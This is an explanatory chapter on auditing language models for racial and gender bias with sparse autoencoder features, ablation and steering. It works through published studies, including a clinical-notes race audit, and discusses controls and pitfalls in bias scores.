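An association between a race feature and the word "cocaine" is a reason to suspect bias. To find out whether the feature affects decisions, the auditor has to change the feature while the model runs and compare the answers with and without the change. The change is simple arithmetic, but the result is hard to interpret because almost any disturbance to a model changes some of its answers, and some disturbances lower a bias score without making the model fairer.

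### Ablation, steering and the indirect effect

Let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ its strength on the activation $x$. Ablation subtracts everything the feature contributes:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Steering adds a fixed amount $c$ of the feature, or removes it if $c$ is negative:

$$x' = x + c\,d_i$$

In the made-up activation used earlier, (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), the gender identity feature has strength 1.9 and direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Ablating the feature leaves (0.06, 0.08, 1.0). Steering with $c = 2$ gives (2.4, 3.2, 1.0).

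Both formulas edit the original activation, which includes the part that the sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild. An auditor who instead ran the model on the rebuilt activation without the feature, (0, 0, 0.9), would also remove that part, which could itself change the answer. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by treating that part, the reconstruction error, as one more component of the model and leaving it in place.

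They measure a feature's influence by its indirect effect. For a prompt $p$ and a paired prompt $p'$, this is

$$\mathrm{IE}_i = m\big(p \mid \mathrm{do}(f_i = f_i(p'))\big) - m(p)$$

Here $m$ is a number that summarises the answer, such as the log-probability of "approve" minus that of "deny". The "do" means the researcher sets the feature to its value on the paired prompt and lets the rest of the model run normally. Suppose $m$ is 1.2 for an applicant with a White-sounding name and 0.8 for the same applicant with a Black-sounding name. If setting one feature to its value from the second prompt lowers $m$ from 1.2 to 1.1, its indirect effect is −0.1, a quarter of the gap.

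When there is no paired prompt, the researcher ablates the feature by setting it to zero. For a bias audit, swapping in the value from a paired prompt is usually more informative, because it tests the output with the feature set as it would be for an applicant from the other group. A value of zero may instead correspond to an applicant with no recognisable group.

### The gradient shortcut

The attribution score from the search for features is a special case of a shortcut that estimates all the indirect effects from two forward runs and one backward run, which computes the gradients:

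$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\big(f_i(p') - f_i(p)\big)$$

Setting $f_i(p')$ to zero gives the attribution score with its sign reversed.

The shortcut assumes that $m$ changes in a straight line as the feature changes. Suppose $m$ rises by 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and the feature's strength on this prompt is 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect of ablation is zero, although the true effect is −1. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the gradient at several points between the feature's strength on the prompt and zero. In this example the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × (0 − 2) gives the correct −1.

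Marks and colleagues use ten points. They found that the simple shortcut was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. An auditor can reasonably rank features with the shortcut, then ablate each of the top few dozen to measure its effect exactly. The auditor should also ablate them together, because two features that carry the same information can each look unimportant while the other is still active.

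### Random features as a control

Suppose a lender's model reads 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The auditor ablates 40 features labelled as about race, then repeats the test with 20 random sets of 40 features.

| Condition (invented figures) | Approved, White-sounding names | Approved, Black-sounding names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
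| 40 race features ablated | 62% | 56% | 6 points |
| 40 random features ablated (average of 20 sets) | 61.5% | 55% | 6.5 points |

Random features shrink the gap by 3.5 points, so only half a point of the reduction is specific to the race features. Without the last row, the auditor would report that race features cause 40% of the gap. If 7 of the 20 random sets shrink the gap at least as much as the race features do, the p-value is (7 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.38, which is no evidence that the race features matter more than random ones. The gap probably shrank because a damaged model is less sensitive to everything in the application, including the name.

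The random-feature control only works if ablating the random features disrupts the model about as much as ablating the features being tested. *REINS* (2026), a study of steering models to refuse harmful requests, uses a common version that sets the same number of randomly chosen features to zero. But most features are inactive on any given token. If 100 of 16,384 are active, a random set of 40 contains on average 0.24 active features, so ablating it usually changes nothing, and any intervention on active features seems to have a large effect by comparison. The auditor should draw the random features from those active on the same tokens, in the same layers and at similar strengths. For steering, the equivalent control is a random direction that changes the activation by the same amount.

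Choosing test prompts for their large gaps creates another false success. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, estimates a bias direction only from pairs in which the grade moved by more than a set threshold. This is sensible for finding the direction, since the other pairs show no bias to explain, but testing on the same pairs would be misleading. Their gaps are large partly because of quirks of wording, and almost any disturbance would shrink them. The final test needs new pairs that were not selected by gap.

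The auditor should also check that the model is still answering the question, because a changed decision means little if it isn't. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* reports that when Llama-3.1-8B was steered in a lending test, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below one half at the layers where steering had an effect.

### Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet

In the best-known attempt to steer bias features, from 2024, Anthropic's researchers amplified some of the millions of features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that is now several generations old. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example with a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness". When the researchers asked the unsteered model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question, it wrote several versions, mostly with "she" and one with "he". At a steering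 factor of 5, it wrote one sentence with "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At a factor of 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered 29 features, for topics including sexism, racism, disability, political ideology and neutrality, by factors from −20 to 20. It measured general ability with two knowledge tests, and social bias with BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Ability hardly changed for any of the features between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

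Within the usable range, several features did roughly what their labels suggested. Raising a pro-life feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9. Turning up "Gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The researchers attribute these side effects to a mismatch between what activates a feature and how the feature changes the answer.

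Prompts, like features, may cause spillover between topics. When Durmus told the model to adopt various views on abortion, its share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. The model may have learned that opinions on the two topics often go together, in which case any method that changes one will tend to change the other.

The two most promising features were "Neutrality and Impartiality" and "Multiple Perspectives". Turning up either one lowered bias scores in all nine of BBQ's categories. At factor 5, "Multiple Perspectives" reduced bias scores by 17% for age and 7% for disability. The neutrality feature slightly lowered accuracy on BBQ, possibly because it made the model avoid questions it should have answered. Anthropic did not report a random-feature control, although the 29 features included some with no obvious link to bias, such as one for Asian food.

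Researchers have since tried to predict the results of steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a feature's geometry predicts how well it steers, and *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict the side effects. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines the mismatch between labels and effects that Anthropic encountered. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses steering to measure how sensitive a model's output is to gender or race, rather than to repair the model. It changes the model's internal representation of these concepts, on the grounds that they are hard to change precisely by editing the text.

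### Removing gender from a biased classifier

Marks and colleagues showed that a person can pick out the features responsible for a bias and remove them, using a method they call SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could get every training example right by detecting gender. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9% of the time.

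To repair it, they:

1. estimated the indirect effects of features on the classifier's accuracy and kept the 67 most influential;
2. read each feature's example texts and promoted words on Neuronpedia, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession;
3. ablated those 55;
4. retrained the classifier on the same biased data, with the features still ablated.

Profession accuracy rose to 88.5% after the ablation and 93.1% after retraining, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. The features were chosen without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy for the worst-treated group (such as male nurses) was still only 50% after ablation alone, but retraining raised it to 92.9%. Ablating random features made essentially no difference in either model, so zeroing an arbitrary set of 55 features isn't enough, though most of the random ones were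 probably inactive.

The main objection is that the task is too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that most of the improvement in Pythia comes from ten of the 55 features. These ten are computed from the model's input before its first layer, so they can only respond to individual words such as "she". Deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies worked even better.

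| Method (Pythia-70M) | Profession accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 24.4% |
| All 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 word-level features ablated | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 ablated | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier retrained | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Features ablated, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |

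The word-deletion figures come from a classifier reading layer 1. At layer 4, which the original experiment used, deletion reached only 86.5%. Still, the objection is a good one, and a reply to the post largely accepts it. The reply points out that SHIFT worked as intended and can reveal a shortcut nobody had noticed, whereas word deletion requires knowing which words to delete. It also concedes that SHIFT may have worked here only because it effectively deleted gendered words.

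The most important cases for an auditor are those where deleting words doesn't work. For example, a patient's race might be implied by the choice of clinic, the language spoken at home and many other details, so removing any single word wouldn't hide it. *SteerRM* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models, which score answers during training, and suppresses features that respond to an answer's formatting. But formatting is also fairly easy to see, so the paper offers little evidence about whether the method works on subtler signals.

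### Removing bias while keeping recognition of groups

A model that can't recognise groups at all would do poorly at many legitimate tasks, such as translating names or answering a question about sickle cell disease. It might not be fairer either. Sun and colleagues, cited by Shan and Mueller, found that safety training can increase implicit bias by making a model less aware of race. Shan and Mueller examine whether ablation can remove stereotypes while leaving recognition intact.

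Their matching task for Gemma-2-9B, described earlier, had 523 prompts, each listing eight names or professions. Matching names to groups served as the control, since the names had known labels and the model should keep this ability. For professions, they measured how far the model's answers were from a reference distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|R) = \sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

$P(c)$ is the share of answers in category $c$, and $R(c)$ is the reference share. The reference was an equal split for race and gender, and came from US labour statistics for education. A score of zero means that $P(c)$ equals $R(c)$ in every category. The top 100 features per layer, up to 4,200 across the model's 42 layers, were then ablated at the last token before each answer.

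| Features ablated | How they were chosen | Name accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | race: 0.910 → 0.599 (−34%) |
| Race of names | correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | race: 0.910 → 1.125 (+24%) |
| Race of names | on both lists | 94.9% → 95.1% | race: 0.910 → 1.784 (+96%) |
| Gender of names | attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | gender: 0.686 → 0.644 (−6%) |
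| Education for professions | attribution | not reported | education: 1.692 → 2.969 (+75%) |
| Education for professions | correlation | not reported | education: 1.692 → 1.172 (−31%) |

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition use separate mechanisms, at least for race and gender. Their best evidence is the first row, where the race bias score fell by a third while the model still recognised nearly all the names.

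The education result shows how ablation can backfire. Before ablation, the model answered "Bachelor" for teachers 75% of the time and "Master" 25%. Afterwards it always answered "Bachelor". For counsellors, its answers went from mostly "Master" to 86% "Bachelor" and 14% "High school". Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse, in which the model defaults to the most common answer because it has lost the features that distinguish one profession from another.

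The same loss of information could explain part of the success on race, because the reference there is an equal split. A model that assigned races to professions at random would score almost perfectly with enough answers. The number of prompts implies only eight answers per profession. With so few, random guessing would score about 0.32 on average (using base-2 logarithms, which match the published figures). The fall from 0.910 to 0.599 is about half the drop to that random-guessing score. Name recognition might withstand the same loss because it is easier, with a clear right answer for most names. Shan and Mueller do not report ablating random features, a test that would help separate the two explanations.

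Other results also suggest damage. Ablating attribution features raised perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the output looks to another language model, by 30% on average, and by 70.5% for the features from the gender and profession task. The race-of-names ablation that worked best raised it by only 3.4%, but when Shan and Mueller asked for the label before the item instead of after it, the race ablations reduced name accuracy and increased racial bias.

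The most influential features responded to dates, numbers, technical terms and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to race. A simpler possibility is that some of these features help the model follow the prompt's list format, which would also explain why the result depends on that format.

Ablating features improved accuracy outside the study's own prompts, on Winogender, a test in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. On the 240 sentences that go against a gender stereotype, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% after ablating attribution features. It rose to 78.3%, about three sentences fewer, after ablating features that were on both lists, even though ablating those had slightly increased gender bias in the main experiment. Because both ablations helped by nearly the same amount, a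 control that ablates random features is needed before crediting the improvement to the gender features.

Removing bias while keeping recognition is plausible, but this study supports it for only one prompt format and does not rule out general damage to the model. Ablating race features in clinical tasks, or removing race and gender directions in hiring tasks, requires the same controls.

### Comparison with prompts and plain directions

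If the goal is to change what a model writes, using features should be compared with asking the model for the change in a prompt. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making two Gemma-2 models include a given concept in their answers, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so answers that mentioned the concept often but made no sense still scored low.

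| Method | Average steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Difference in means is about the simplest way to get a direction. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it:

$$w = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

It beat sparse autoencoder features despite needing only 144 example texts per concept. Wu and colleagues accept that poor feature labels partly explain this result, since they took each concept from a feature's automatic label and then tested whether the feature produced it. Arad and colleagues later got much better results on the same benchmark by dropping features that have little effect on the output, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that features can outperform simple baselines. An auditor can no longer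 assume that features steer badly, but should still compare them with a plain direction and a prompt.

Plain directions have also done well on bias tests. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed one direction for each of eight kinds of bias in Mistral 7B, using 300 pairs of BBQ questions with more and less stereotyped answers. Steering with these directions raised average accuracy on BBQ by 12.8 points, compared with 8.9 for an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Steering also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by only 3.9 points, compared with 16.3 for the instruction. For questions about religion, the instruction worked better than steering.

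The comparison with prompting matters less when the auditor wants to know why a model treats two groups differently. An instruction to be fair may improve the answers, but it changes much of the model's processing at once, so the auditor can't tell which feature was responsible. Explaining the difference requires a targeted intervention, even if it would make a poor repair. An auditor who wants to repair the model should use whatever works best on new cases.

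### When a lower bias score means fewer answers

Much of the evidence that steering reduces bias comes from BBQ, whose score can fall because the model stops answering. In one BBQ question, a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old planned a meeting, and the model has to identify who forgot it. In the ambiguous version, the text gives no clue, so the right answer is "cannot be determined". In the clear version, the text says who forgot.

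Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that the score for ambiguous questions is a product of two things:

$$s_{\text{amb}} = A\,(2q - 1)$$

$A$ is the share of questions on which the model names a person, and $q$ is the share of those answers that match the stereotype. Suppose a model names someone 90% of the time and 65% of those answers match the stereotype. Its score is 0.9 × (2 × 0.65 − 1) = 0.27. If steering makes it name someone only 30% of the time, the score falls to 0.09, even though 65% of its answers still match the stereotype. The score for clear questions has the form $2q - 1$, with no factor for how often the model answers.

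Li and colleagues then tested a steering direction made from the average difference between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing this direction lowered the ambiguous score in all 11 categories of BBQ, but lowered the clear score in only 8. The clear score got worse for age and religion. In a separate check on 1,500 clear questions, 20.8% of the answers switched to "cannot be determined", although the text gave the answer. For religion, 83.2% of the answers switched, and accuracy on clear questions fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. Judged by the ambiguous score alone, removing the direction would have looked successful in every category.

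This setting was chosen as a stress test, and the problem does not always occur. Across 99 combinations of model, layer and strength, the change in answering typically explained only 4% of the change in score. It explained more than half of the change in 17% of the combinations and all of it in 11%. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering left the ambiguous score unchanged and lowered the clear score in all six categories tested, with little change in how often the model answered. An auditor can't tell in advance whether a given model will have this problem, so it is worth counting the answers every time.

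Removing a random direction changed nothing in these tests, but this is a weak control because very little of the activation usually lies along a random direction, so the method removes very little. The comparison with prompting is more useful. On questions about age, a one-line instruction reduced stereotyped choices among the questions the model still answered, while removing the feature's direction slightly increased them.

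To fix this, Li and colleagues build a direction from gradients. It raises the non-stereotyped option relative to the stereotyped one and, for small changes, does not affect "cannot be determined". On new questions in Qwen2.5-7B, it changed the rate of "cannot be determined" by half a point, compared with 7 points for the original direction, and had four times the effect on preference. Other directions built from the same gradients did about as well, so holding "cannot be determined" fixed may not explain the improvement. In Llama-3.2-3B, where the original direction did not have this problem, the new one slightly worsened the preference for stereotypes.

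These results cast doubt on some earlier successes. In Siddique and colleagues' example of successful steering, the model is asked which of two people in a car was driving when it ran a red light, and steering changes the answer from "David Li" to "Can't answer". The new answer is correct, but they report one accuracy figure per category, so a larger gain on ambiguous questions could hide a loss on clear ones. Anthropic's neutrality feature should also be checked for a loss on clear questions, because it lowered both bias and accuracy.

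Refusals can also hide an existing bias. *Silenced Biases* uses steering to make models refuse less often, and finds unfair preferences that safety training had concealed. In a lending or triage audit, the equivalent of "cannot be determined" might be "refer to a human". If ablating a race feature closes the approval gap, the auditor should check how many applications from each group the model now refers, and whether it still decides the straightforward ones correctly.

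## A worked audit of patient race in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied every step described so far to a race feature. They found it in hospital notes, relabelled it, recorded what else activated it, raised its activation to see whether the model's judgements changed, and ablated it to see whether that removed the bias. They used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with a public dictionary of about 16,000 features at one middle layer of each.

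### Finding the feature

The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Ahsan and Wallace took one discharge summary for each adult who identified as White or Black and recorded each feature's highest strength in that summary. They then trained a sparse probe to predict race from those strengths. In both models, the feature with the largest weight responded to the term "African-American".

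Used alone, this feature separated the two groups with an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. This means that a random Black patient's note scores higher on the feature than a random White patient's 63% or 72% of the time, counting ties as half. That is clearly better than chance, but far too unreliable to identify an individual patient's race.

Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, and Ahsan and Wallace take this to mean that the task requires more than spotting a word. Whether that follows depends on whose notes mention race. Suppose one patient in ten was Black, roughly the share that *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found in the same database. If every mention were in a Black patient's note, 43% of those notes would contain one, and a feature that only detected the word would have an AUROC of 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.715.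 If the mentions were spread evenly, its AUROC would be only 0.52. Recomputing the AUROC on the notes that never mention race would show whether the feature detects more than the word.

### Race in notes that never mention it

Clinical notes contain information about a patient's race even after explicit mentions are removed. Adam and colleagues deleted terms such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes on about 28,000 patients in Boston and 30,000 in New York, then trained simple classifiers to predict race from counts of the remaining words. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73.

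Some of the predictive words name illnesses that are more common among Black patients, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others may reflect differences in care. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was White, although there is no medical reason for Black patients to bruise less, so nurses may be missing skin damage on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. In New York, the word "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. Ahsan and Wallace's list of race-predicting features in Gemma-2-9B is similar, with features for patients described as "interactive" and for family relationships listed after the "African-American" feature.

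Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and in about three-quarters of cases they said they were guessing. This result isn't comparable with the classifier's 0.83, because the researchers had picked four notes that a model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about. The model would also have scored about 50% on those ten notes. The survey still shows that a clinician reviewing a model's output would struggle to notice that a note had revealed the patient's race.

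Adam and colleagues used a simulation to show how this could cause harm. They invented a treatment, assigned it less often to eligible Black patients than to eligible White ones, and trained a model on the redacted notes to recommend it. Deleting race from the notes only narrowed the gap, from 30 points in the training decisions to nearly 10 in the model's recommendations.

### Relabelling the features on clinical text

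Ahsan and Wallace found that several of Neuronpedia's labels didn't fit the hospital notes. Feature 14880 in the smaller model is labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge summaries it is active on aortic and mitral valve replacements and tube changes. Another feature, labeled as being about highway development, is active on the word "bypass" in notes about blood vessels.

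Llama-3.1-70B wrote a new label for each feature from the ten clinical excerpts that activated it most and ten that didn't activate it. The new label for feature 14880 refers to medical procedures and replacements, "often involving valves or other devices". This label is more useful in a hospital but no more complete than the old one, because the feature seems to respond to replacing a part in either a car or a heart.

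Clinical text can mislead a labeller too. Llama described one feature in the larger model as being about Russian or Russian-speaking patients, but the researchers checked by hand and found that it responds to any ethnicity. "Russian" is one of the strongest predictors of White race in Adam and colleagues' Boston notes, so Russian-speaking patients may have dominated the top excerpts.

### Cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds

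Many of the race feature's strongest activations in the notes were on "Black" and "African-American". Some were on preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients. Others were on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. A race feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had similar top examples, including a note about a woman whose son was in prison.

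Because the pattern appears in three models from two developers, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one dictionary. But the evidence is only a set of top excerpts, which don't show how often the feature is active on "cocaine" or whether "alcohol" activates it just as much. The feature could also be active on "cocaine" because the note has already called the patient African-American, since by a middle layer the activation on that word carries information from earlier in the note. An auditor could check by inserting "history of cocaine use" and "history of alcohol use" into notes that never mention race.

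Such an association is also hard to trace to its source, because Google has not published Gemma's training text. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, studied ClinicalBERT, a small language model whose training text, the MIMIC-III notes, can be checked. Soetan put descriptions such as "black male" into 98 sentences from those notes, hid one word, and compared the probability of that word with its probability for a White man. Soetan then counted words in the notes to check whether they used the hidden word more for that group.

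"Refused" appears about twice as often in notes for Black patients as in notes for White patients (15.4 versus 7.8 times per 10,000 tokens). Yet ClinicalBERT gives the word a lower probability for Black women than for White men. It also gives "agitated" a lower probability for Black patients of both sexes, contrary to the stereotype. Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant findings (65.6%) contradict the notes, and concludes that the bias mostly arises inside the model.

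That percentage is not reliable. The detailed results list 17 significant findings, not 32. The word counts also seem to be tiny, because every rate given for Black patients matches a whole number of occurrences in 13,000 tokens. If so, "agitated" occurred six times in Black patients' notes, and its rate of 4.6 is indistinguishable from the 4.4 for White patients. The comparison still counts as two contradictions. Soetan calls the contradictions "bias amplification", but the term fits "refused" poorly, because there the model reverses the pattern in the notes. That result does suggest that an auditor can't infer even the direction of a model's association from its training text.

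### Steering a judgement about belligerence

To test whether the race feature affects judgements, Ahsan and Wallace gave each Gemma model 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The model had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and then give its reasoning.

| Feature raised | Model | Change in share of "yes" answers | Answers stating that race |
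|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Gemma-2-2B | +0.51 | 100% |
| Black | Gemma-2-9B | +0.80 | 78% |
| White | Gemma-2-2B | −0.01 | 80% |
| White | Gemma-2-9B | +0.09 | 100% |

In one example, the unsteered 2B model wrote that the note did not mention race and answered no. With the feature raised, it wrote "African American", answered yes, and cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

The size of these effects depends on how far the researchers raised the feature. They added a multiple $\alpha$ of the strongest activation on that input, and chose $\alpha$ by trying values from 0.01 to 5 on 100 other notes and computing

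$$\frac{\text{share of "yes" answers}}{\text{perplexity}}$$

This rule favours the strength that produces the most "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent, and the share of "yes" answers is also the experiment's outcome measure. Choosing $\alpha$ on separate notes guards against a chance result, but the rises of 0.51 and 0.80 are still closer to the feature's maximum effect than to its normal effect. They don't estimate how much more often the model would call a patient belligerent because a note says "African-American". To measure that, an auditor could set the feature to its usual strength in notes that use the term, or add the term to the notes and compare the answers.

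The White feature is a useful comparison, particularly if the researchers chose its strength by the same rule, but it is not closely matched to the Black feature. In the middle layers they could find only features that also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell", so they used features from later layers, where a change has fewer layers left to influence the answer. The multiples in the 9B model also differed, at 0.9 for the White feature and 0.06 for the Black one.

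Random features would make a better control. In the 9B model, "yes" answers rose by 80 points, but only 78% of answers described the patient as Black. At least a few patients were therefore newly labeled "belligerent" without being described as Black, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from race.

### Explanations that leave out race

Ahsan and Wallace searched the steered models' reasoning for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. They call the reasoning unfaithful, meaning it leaves out what produced the answer.

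The omission is striking because the race feature was the only thing they had changed. But the prompt asks for the answer first, so the model wrote its reasoning afterwards, and that reasoning could not have led to the answer. The model may also have no way to report the cause, which was an edit to its activations. A stricter test would state the patient's race in the note, let the model reason before answering, and examine cases where changing the race changes the answer. Even without that test, an auditor shouldn't treat an explanation that omits race as evidence that race had no effect.

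### Ablation on invented patients

Ahsan and Wallace first tried to reduce bias in an easy task. For each condition, they asked the models 500 times to invent a patient with that condition and include the patient's race. They chose conditions on which the race feature was strongly active. They then compared ablating that feature with adding an instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics.

| Condition | Model | Share of Black patients | With instruction | With feature ablated |
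|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Ablation lowered the share by 34 points on average, and the instruction lowered it by 18. The original shares were plainly too high, but the study sets no target, and zero would also be wrong for conditions that are more common among Black women. Part of the drop from ablation may come from reconstruction error, because the researchers appear to have run the model on rebuilt activations. Running it on activations rebuilt with the race feature left in would show how much of the drop comes from that error.

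### Ablation on patient notes

The harder tasks used real accounts of hospital stays, each edited to make one version with a Black patient and one with a White patient. The model had to say whether the patient was at risk of a condition. Another task used Q-Pain, a set of invented cases in which every patient should receive pain relief. Ahsan and Wallace measured the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", called the margin, and how much this margin differed between the two versions. They then ablated seven race-related features in the smaller model and nine in the larger.

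| Task | Model | Gap in margin before ablation (Black minus White) | Change in margin from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain relief | Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Pain relief | Gemma-2-9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. If the model had a 50% chance of answering "yes" for a White patient, a gap of 0.51 would raise the chance to 62% for the matching Black patient, and a gap of 0.15 would raise it to 54%. If the model were already nearly certain of its answer, neither gap would change the probability much. The larger model was less likely to recommend pain relief for Black patients than for White patients, while the smaller model was more likely to.

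Gaps of this size may never show up in a model's answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested 14 newer models on the Q-Pain cases in November 2026. Across these and a second set of cases, none of its 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The study recorded answers rather than margins, so it could have missed small shifts. Its bounds on group differences were also looser for opioid decisions than for pain ratings.

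The percentages in the last column may understate the effect of ablation, because they compare the change with the whole margin instead of with the racial gap. If the margin were 10.15 for a Black patient and 10.00 for the matching White patient, removing the entire gap would change the margin by only 1.5%. Ablation cut the gap by 0.05 for fibroids (about a tenth of the original gap) and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension (about a sixth), and had no effect in the other three tasks. Ablating race features in five layers at once changed the margin by about the same amounts.

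A one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race did better, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task it over-corrected, and the model leaned towards "yes" for White patients instead.

These results also show that an active race feature isn't enough to establish bias, since no race feature moved the margin by more than about 0.07 in the clinical tasks. Ahsan describes the tool differently in *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, a Northeastern University news article about the study, saying it will "light up" to show that race is "informing the output".

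### Is race spread across clinical concepts?

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the model represents race in a few places in simple tasks, but that in realistic tasks this representation is dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts. Removing the bias could then mean ablating features the model needs for medical tasks. An auditor would also have to work out whether each active clinical feature encoded race.

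The two versions of each note contained the same illnesses, drugs and family details, so none of those could have produced the gap by hinting at race. The gap had to start with the inserted words. For the explanation to hold, the term "African-American" must change how the model represents other things in the note, such as a mention of cocaine.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, supports the idea that race is harder to locate than gender. When OLMo-7B, an open model, invented patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were female, against about 76% in US studies. The team recorded part of the model's activation on the word "Male" in "The patient is Male", then inserted it at the last token of the disease name while the model invented a patient, trying each layer in turn.

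One middle layer, the 18th, controlled gender. Pasting the activation in at its normal strength did not flip the patient's gender, but at double strength or more, every patient became male, and the text stayed about as fluent. An activation taken from the word "prostate" worked just as well. It even turned "she" into "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other professions. (The need for double strength suggests that this layer can override gender, not that it is the only place where gender is stored.)

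For race, an early layer and several middle ones had some influence, and changing any single layer had a weaker effect than it did for gender. Ahsan and colleagues got better results by changing up to 11 neighbouring layers together. Race was therefore spread across several layers even in the easy task of inventing a patient.

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found a further difference between how models represent stated and implied race. They trained separate probes on MIMIC-III sentences that name a patient's race and on sentences that only hint at it through a language or country. Across three open models, the probes for stated race pointed to words such as "African" and "Asian", and those for implied race pointed to words such as "Haiti" and "Russia". The two kinds of cue involved partly different neurons. An auditor who ablates only an "African-American" feature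 could therefore leave the model's response to a patient's language or birthplace largely unchanged.

Hu and colleagues also asked the models to guess race from the hints alone, and Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. On notes the models had misclassified, reversing the effect of neurons tied to explicit racial terms eliminated the main error in all three models, while reversing those tied to countries and languages removed only part of it. Nearly all of Llama's misclassified notes were for White patients labelled Asian, so anything that suppressed the answer "Asian" would have looked like an improvement. A test on correctly classified Asian patients would be needed to rule that out.

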